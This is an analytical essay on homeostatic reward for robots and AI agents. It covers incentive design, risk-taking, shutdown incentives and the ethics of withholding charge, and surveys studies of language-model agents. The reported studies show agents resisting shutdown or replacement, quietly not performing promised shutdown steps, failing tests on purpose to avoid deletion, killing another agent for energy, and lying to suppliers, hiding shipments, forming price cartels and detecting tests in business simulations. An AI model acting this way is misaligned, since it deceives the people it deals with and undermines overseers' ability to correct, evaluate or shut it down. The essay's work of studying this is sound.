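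Finding the best incentives can be hard even when the owner knows everything about the agent. In Zhang and Parkes's model, the agent adds each incentive to its own reward, and the interested party has a spending limit. They proved that the problem is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. No known method solves every large case quickly. In their tests, parents tried to get a simulated child to walk home from school without stopping at the park. Their program took four to seven minutes to plan the incentives on a map of 20 squares. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, proved a similar hardness result and found fast approximate methods for two restricted kinds of problem.

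These results don't carry over directly to a homeostatic robot, because the values of its incentives can't simply be added together. Ten incentives of 10 points each are together worth much less to it than ten times the value of the first, so a planner would also have to keep track of the robot's charge.

Yılmaz and colleagues consider an agent that is wrong about how the world works. Their method works backwards from the last step of the job. At each step, it finds the cheapest payments that would make the agent choose each possible action, given the agent's beliefs, and then selects the action that leaves the payer best off. In 20 small random problems, the payer promised more to a mistaken agent than to a well-informed one but paid less, because much of the promised money depended on outcomes that the agent wrongly thought likely.

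An owner could do the same to a robot. Suppose the owner offers 14 points of charge for each load it inspects, and the robot believes that half of its loads are inspected when the true figure is one in ten. The robot takes the job because it expects 7 points per load and uses 6, but it receives an average of only 1.4. The agent in the study only earns less than it expected, while the robot loses an average of 4.6 points of charge per load. If the robot learns from changes in its battery level, it may discover the mistake after a few loads that bring no charge, provided it still has enough left to act on the discovery.

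## What happens when an agent must work to keep running

If a robot can charge only by working, the person who decides how much charge it gets for its work also decides whether it keeps running. A robot that plans ahead may then have reasons to turn down dangerous jobs, build up reserves and oppose anyone who wants to switch it off or give it less charge for its work. How strong these reasons are depends on details of the homeostatic drive that a designer might choose without much thought.

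### Dangerous jobs

Suppose the delivery robot with the locked charger has a set point of 80 per cent, and its route crosses a building site where something might destroy it. A delivery uses 10 points of charge, and one step later the charger adds up to 30 points, stopping at 80 per cent. If we count a destroyed robot as having a flat battery, its drive is 64. The robot uses no charge while idle, so refusing the job is worth 0.

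| Charge before the job (%) | Value of a safe delivery | Value if destroyed | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +0.6 | −63 | 0.9% |
| 50 | +6.5 | −55 | 10.6% |
| 30 | +13.3 | −39 | 25.4% |

A nearly full robot will not cross the site unless the crossing is very safe, while one low on charge will accept a one in four chance of destruction. If the robot also loses charge while idle and has no other work, staying put leads to a flat battery, so it has reason to accept almost any risk. An owner who keeps a robot short of charge to make it work harder also makes it more willing to risk destruction.

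A robot with a task reward would be cautious too. If it gets a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel at every step and has a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted future reward is 100. It loses only 1 by skipping a parcel, so it should refuse any delivery with more than a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot. Its caution doesn't vary with its battery level, as long as it can always recharge.

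### Reserves and pay cuts

The set point limits how much charge the robot keeps in its battery, but not how much credit it keeps at the dock. Suppose the cleaning robot, which loses 1 point an hour, expects a 100-hour holiday with no new dirt. A battery at 80 would be flat after 80 hours, so the robot has a reason to save 20 points of credit beforehand. At a net gain of 4 points a load, that takes five extra loads. The owner would probably be pleased with the extra cleaning, but the robot could also prepare by leaving some dirt on the floor and collecting it during the holiday.

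Reducing what a robot receives for each job matters less than one might expect. An example is the robot that loses 1 unit an hour and uses 6 more on a job. When it receives 16 units per job, it swings between 5 units below its set point and 4 above, and its average drive is 0.085. When it receives 8, it works every other hour and never strays more than 1 unit from its set point, so its average drive falls to 0.005. It works five times as much, but the drive has no term for effort, so in a perfectly steady world the robot would be slightly better off receiving 8.

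The robot has a reason to resist a cut in the energy it receives for work only if the world is uncertain or the new rate is too low to keep it running. At 6.5 units an hour, it loses half a unit an hour even if it never stops working, so a charge of 80 units lasts 160 hours. Resisting that cut matters as much to the robot as avoiding a flat battery. If a person sets the rate, the robot may also have a reason to influence that person.

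### The off switch

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of self-preservation in AI agents, summarises two formal results about shutdown. In the first, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most reward functions, an agent that plans for the long run does best by avoiding permanent shutdown, because shutdown cuts off every other outcome. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent can end up in any of ten situations, one of which is being off. If we assign their values at random, being off will be the best only one time in ten.

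Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that an agent certain of its goal has a reason to disable its off switch if the person controlling the switch is not perfectly rational. An agent that is unsure what people want can treat a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something wrong. A homeostatic agent has no such uncertainty, because its drive doesn't include its owner's wishes.

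These arguments apply to capable planners in general, including those with task rewards. They don't show that every agent will resist shutdown. To resist, an agent must be able to foresee the shutdown and do something about it, and its reward must make being off worse than staying on. A robot that learns only by trial and error can't learn from a permanent shutdown.

Drive-reduction reward is unusual because the robot gains from staying on only if its present drive is higher than the weighted average it expects in future. As shown earlier, its total reward is the present drive minus that average. If the owner switches it off and the run ends there, its total is 0. At 50 per cent charge, with a drive of 9 and an expected average of 1, staying on is worth 8. At 80 per cent, with a drive of 0 and the same expected average, staying on is worth −1, so the robot would do slightly better switched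 off. An owner could remove its reason to resist by charging it before switching it off.

Whether a robot avoids being switched off depends on what its program counts while it is off. If the battery slowly drains in storage and the program counts the growing deficit, even a fully charged robot has a reason to avoid the switch. One way to stop a robot from jamming its battery gauge was to treat shutdown as a very large drive. The robot would then protect its real charge, but it would also avoid the owner's off switch.

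### Treasure behind poison

Researchers have tested the conflict between tasks and survival mainly in language models. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight of them on a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reaching an energy source added 50. The researchers told the models that an agent would die if it ran out of energy, but did not tell them to stay alive.

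In one experiment, researchers told the agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The way was clear in the safe version, but in the other the agent had to cross a poison area and was warned that it would "die soon" if it stepped there.

| Model | Compliance, safe path (%) | Compliance, poison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 |
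| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 33 |

Average compliance across the models fell from 94 to 65 per cent. Each model's rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six runs per condition, so 33 per cent probably means two runs out of six. The differences between individual models are therefore uncertain.

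It is also unclear whether the agents were protecting themselves. An agent that dies on the way doesn't get the treasure, so one that cared only about the treasure might also stop at the edge of the poison. The models with perfect compliance advanced about seven squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they apparently walked into the poison as instructed and died before they reached the treasure. A better test would let the agent deliver the treasure and die afterwards.

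In another experiment, two agents with 20 units of energy each stood side by side in a world with no food. GPT-4o killed the other agent for its energy in 83 per cent of trials, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its own in 83 per cent. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attacks to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests the original attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the model could equally have been completing whichever kind of story the instructions suggested.

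### Later tests of self-preservation

Nobody seems to have repeated the poison experiment with newer models, but others have tested the same conflict in office work. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) comes closest to coupling an agent's work to its survival. It told an agent that the company would dismiss it after a run of losses, and found that models that worked properly under normal conditions could turn to risky behaviour under this threat.

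Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 15 models and 142 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated person left the agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to shut itself down or whether to hand its work to a replacement. The agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26 per cent of 6,944 episodes. The rate for each model ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the types of decision, the rate was highest, at 69 per cent, for giving up access or computing power. Agents seldom refused openly. In 35 per cent of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the required step and never did.

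Some of this behaviour protected the agent, and some protected its work. Agents deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, compared with 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Refusing to shut down is therefore not always a sign of a survival instinct.

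The evidence on threats is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study where telling agents they faced permanent termination had no clear effect on how often they took a forbidden shortcut. In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues could read the reasoning of three models. Two of these labeled almost every episode a test but still showed self-preservation.

### Software that has to pay its way

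A software agent's closest equivalent to a battery is a bank account that covers its running costs. *Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced a simulated vending machine business to test whether language models could keep doing a simple job for a long time. The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year. The model finds suppliers, bargains by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the simulation ends early if the model misses payment for more than ten days in a row.

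The fee puts little pressure on the agent. An agent that bought and sold nothing could pay it for 250 days and would need only $230 more to pay it for the whole year. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary of the test, says the agent also pays $100 for each million tokens, or fragments of text, that it writes. A typical run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, so if both figures are right, the agent pays $6,000 to $10,000 a year for tokens, far more than the $730 fee for the machine.

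Even so, the best models end the year with thousands of dollars they don't need to survive. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A homeostatic agent would have stopped once its account held enough to be safe. These models kept going because they were instructed to make as much money as possible, and that instruction is a task reward stated in words.

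The misconduct is therefore better evidence about the pursuit of profit than about survival. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. In a version where several models run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements in a contest that July. But Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest balance, never lied, so success did not require dishonesty.

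Some models also recognize that they are being tested. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth, recalled the test's published description and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up. Its behavior in the test may be a poor guide to how it would run a real business.

Later tests have moved to larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026), which covers vending at several sites, lists others that simulate a supermarket, a single online store and a group of stores with a shared warehouse. Andon Labs has also run a test with real money, which began on 30 November 2026. As Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes, three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a debit card and no human help. All 15 lost money. The figures on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*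 give these averages:

| Model | Total sales, five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three, much as the robot with the free charger did best by staying on it. If the businesses had kept losing money at the same average rate, $1,000 would have lasted about two and a half weeks, so an agent that had to pay for its own computing would soon have stopped.

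### A need in a prompt is not a drive

None of these language models is a homeostatic agent. Telling a model that it will die at zero energy does not give it an internal variable to regulate. The model receives no reward when the number in its instructions changes, and it does not learn from the change. The computer running the model also stays on when the model's character dies. On Vending-Bench, running GPT-6 Sol for a simulated year costs $104 in real fees, which the vending machine's simulated earnings can't cover.

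The experiments show how models trained largely on human writing respond to a description of danger, but they provide much less evidence about an agent trained from the start to reduce a drive. Such an agent might be safer, because its total reward has a ceiling and a full battery leaves it little to gain. It might also be harder to influence with words, because the one sentence about a game that changed GPT-4o's behaviour would not change the reading on a battery gauge.

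### Guaranteeing the charge

The main remedy is to give the agent enough energy to keep running and attach the work to a second need, one it can fail to meet without shutting down. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot unlocks the charger and adds a second internal variable, the tally, with a set point of 50. The tally falls by 1 every hour and rises by 4 when the dock registers a load. The robot needs 25 loads in 100 hours to keep the tally steady, the same number it needed when each load gave it 10 points of charge.

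The arrangement is much safer. If the dirt runs out or the scale breaks, the tally falls, but the robot stays on and can call for help. The owner can set large penalties for gravel without stranding the robot. It no longer has to accept a dangerous job to avoid a flat battery.

Lowering the stakes had a similar effect in Zhang and colleagues' test. When agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, they blocked the change in 12 per cent of episodes, down from 24 per cent. The drop came from cases in which agents cited their own fate. Cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12 per cent of all episodes, so guaranteeing survival would probably not reduce them.

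A robot that cleans to raise a tally is less strongly motivated than one that cleans to get charge. If cleaning overheats the motors, the robot that needs charge must eventually clean anyway, while the other can leave its tally low indefinitely. Similarly, as rewards became harder to earn, Hursh and Roma's monkeys did more total work for food but generally less for sweetened water, which they could do without.

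The tally is also easier to fake than a battery level, because a robot with a false reading of 50 never runs short of anything it physically needs and can stand still indefinitely. A physical need would be harder to fake. For example, the dock might wipe the robot's camera lens after each load, though a robot that fell behind would then have to clean with a dirty lens.

Someone also has to design the second need by choosing the tally's set point, its rate of decline and the credit for a load, and nothing in the robot's body suggests values for these. The tally is equivalent to the cabled robot's ledger, so it is a task reward that satiates. Removing the threat to survival also removes most of what distinguished the coupling from ordinary reward design.

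A compromise is to give the robot a minimum charge without work and make it work for the rest. Suppose the delivery robot's charger always tops it up to 20 per cent. At that level, its drive is 36, so it still has a strong reason to work, but refusing a job no longer leads to a flat battery. It would accept up to a 37 per cent risk of destruction on the building site. Raising the minimum to 50 per cent cuts this to about 11 per cent, but it also cuts the most the robot can gain by working back to its set point from 36 to 9. The owner has to decide how much motivation to give up for a more cautious robot.

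### If the robot could suffer

A drive is a number, and computing it does not show that a robot feels hunger. If a future robot did feel hunger, withholding charge until it worked would be close to coercion. People also have to work to eat, but an employer does not usually create the worker's hunger, control the only food and decide how fast the worker starves. The robot's owner may do all three. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that people who create such beings would owe them more than they owe to human strangers, much as parents have special duties to their children. It would be hard to defend a parent who withheld food until a child did chores, and the same may be true of an owner who withholds charge until a robot works.

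The best-known defence of robot servants is *Designing People to Serve*, by the philosopher Steve Petersen. He imagines artificial people with the same moral standing as humans, built to love doing laundry as humans love food, and argues that making them doesn't necessarily wrong them. Evolution gave humans desires they didn't choose, and we still call humans free. If natural selection had produced people who loved laundry, they would be as free as we are, and so would exact copies of them made in a factory. Petersen also argues that the owner doesn't use them merely as a means, because doing laundry is their own goal.

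Petersen answers the objection that this is a poor sort of life by suggesting that the laundry lover might prefer laundry to Shakespeare after trying both. Even if its life is worse than a sculptor's, building a sculptor instead would have created somebody else, so the laundry lover can't complain of having missed a better life. Petersen admits that he sometimes still feels something is "ethically fishy" here.

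This defence fits a task reward much better than a coupling. Petersen's robot enjoys laundry, while the coupled robot does laundry to get charge. He says that if the artificial people reasoned their way out of their love of laundry, it would be wrong to make them do it anyway. A locked charger likewise forces a robot to work when it would rather not. The argument about existence may excuse creating the robot, but it doesn't excuse withholding charge later, because that harms a robot that already exists.

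Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, reject Petersen's conclusion even for cheerful servants, such as Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would burn off his legs to make his owner smile. They argue that a being with human-level moral status should understand its own worth, and that its designers wrong it if they build it to value itself far below its owner. Petersen could reply that his laundry lover need not think itself inferior to anyone, and that he too rules out building people to crave dangerous tasks. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that servants have historically tended to die early, because when there aren't enough resources for both, the master has them.

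Schwitzgebel and Garza's second objection is about how the servant came by its values. They compare two conscious probes that happily fly into the Sun to collect data. The first wants to do this from the moment it is switched on, while the second grows up, considers other lives and chooses solar science. They think the second owns its choice more fully, even if the two are otherwise identical, and that any AI able to reflect on its values should have time to explore others. Petersen's factory copy is meant to show that origins don't matter. The two sides could partly agree on a laundry lover that spent some years trying other things first, but it might then no longer want to serve its owner. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that such an AI could be less useful and more dangerous. In *Against Safety and Alignment*, Schwitzgebel (2025) goes further and says that human-like AI must be able to choose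 against human interests.

The coupled robot does surprisingly well on self-respect, because it works only for its own sake and not out of devotion to its owner. It does badly on freedom, and how badly depends on how much it receives for each job. A robot that loses 1 unit an hour and uses 6 on a job has nine hours in ten to itself if it receives 16 units a job, but no free time if it receives 7.

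Guaranteeing the robot a minimum charge, whether or not it works, would improve its position and take relatively little charge. An idle cleaning robot needs 100 points to keep running for 100 hours, compared with the 250 it receives for doing its job. But a robot held at 20 per cent with a set point of 80 would still be hungry all the time. If hunger is what makes the arrangement coercive, the owner would have to supply enough charge to end the hunger, and the robot would then have no reason to clean.
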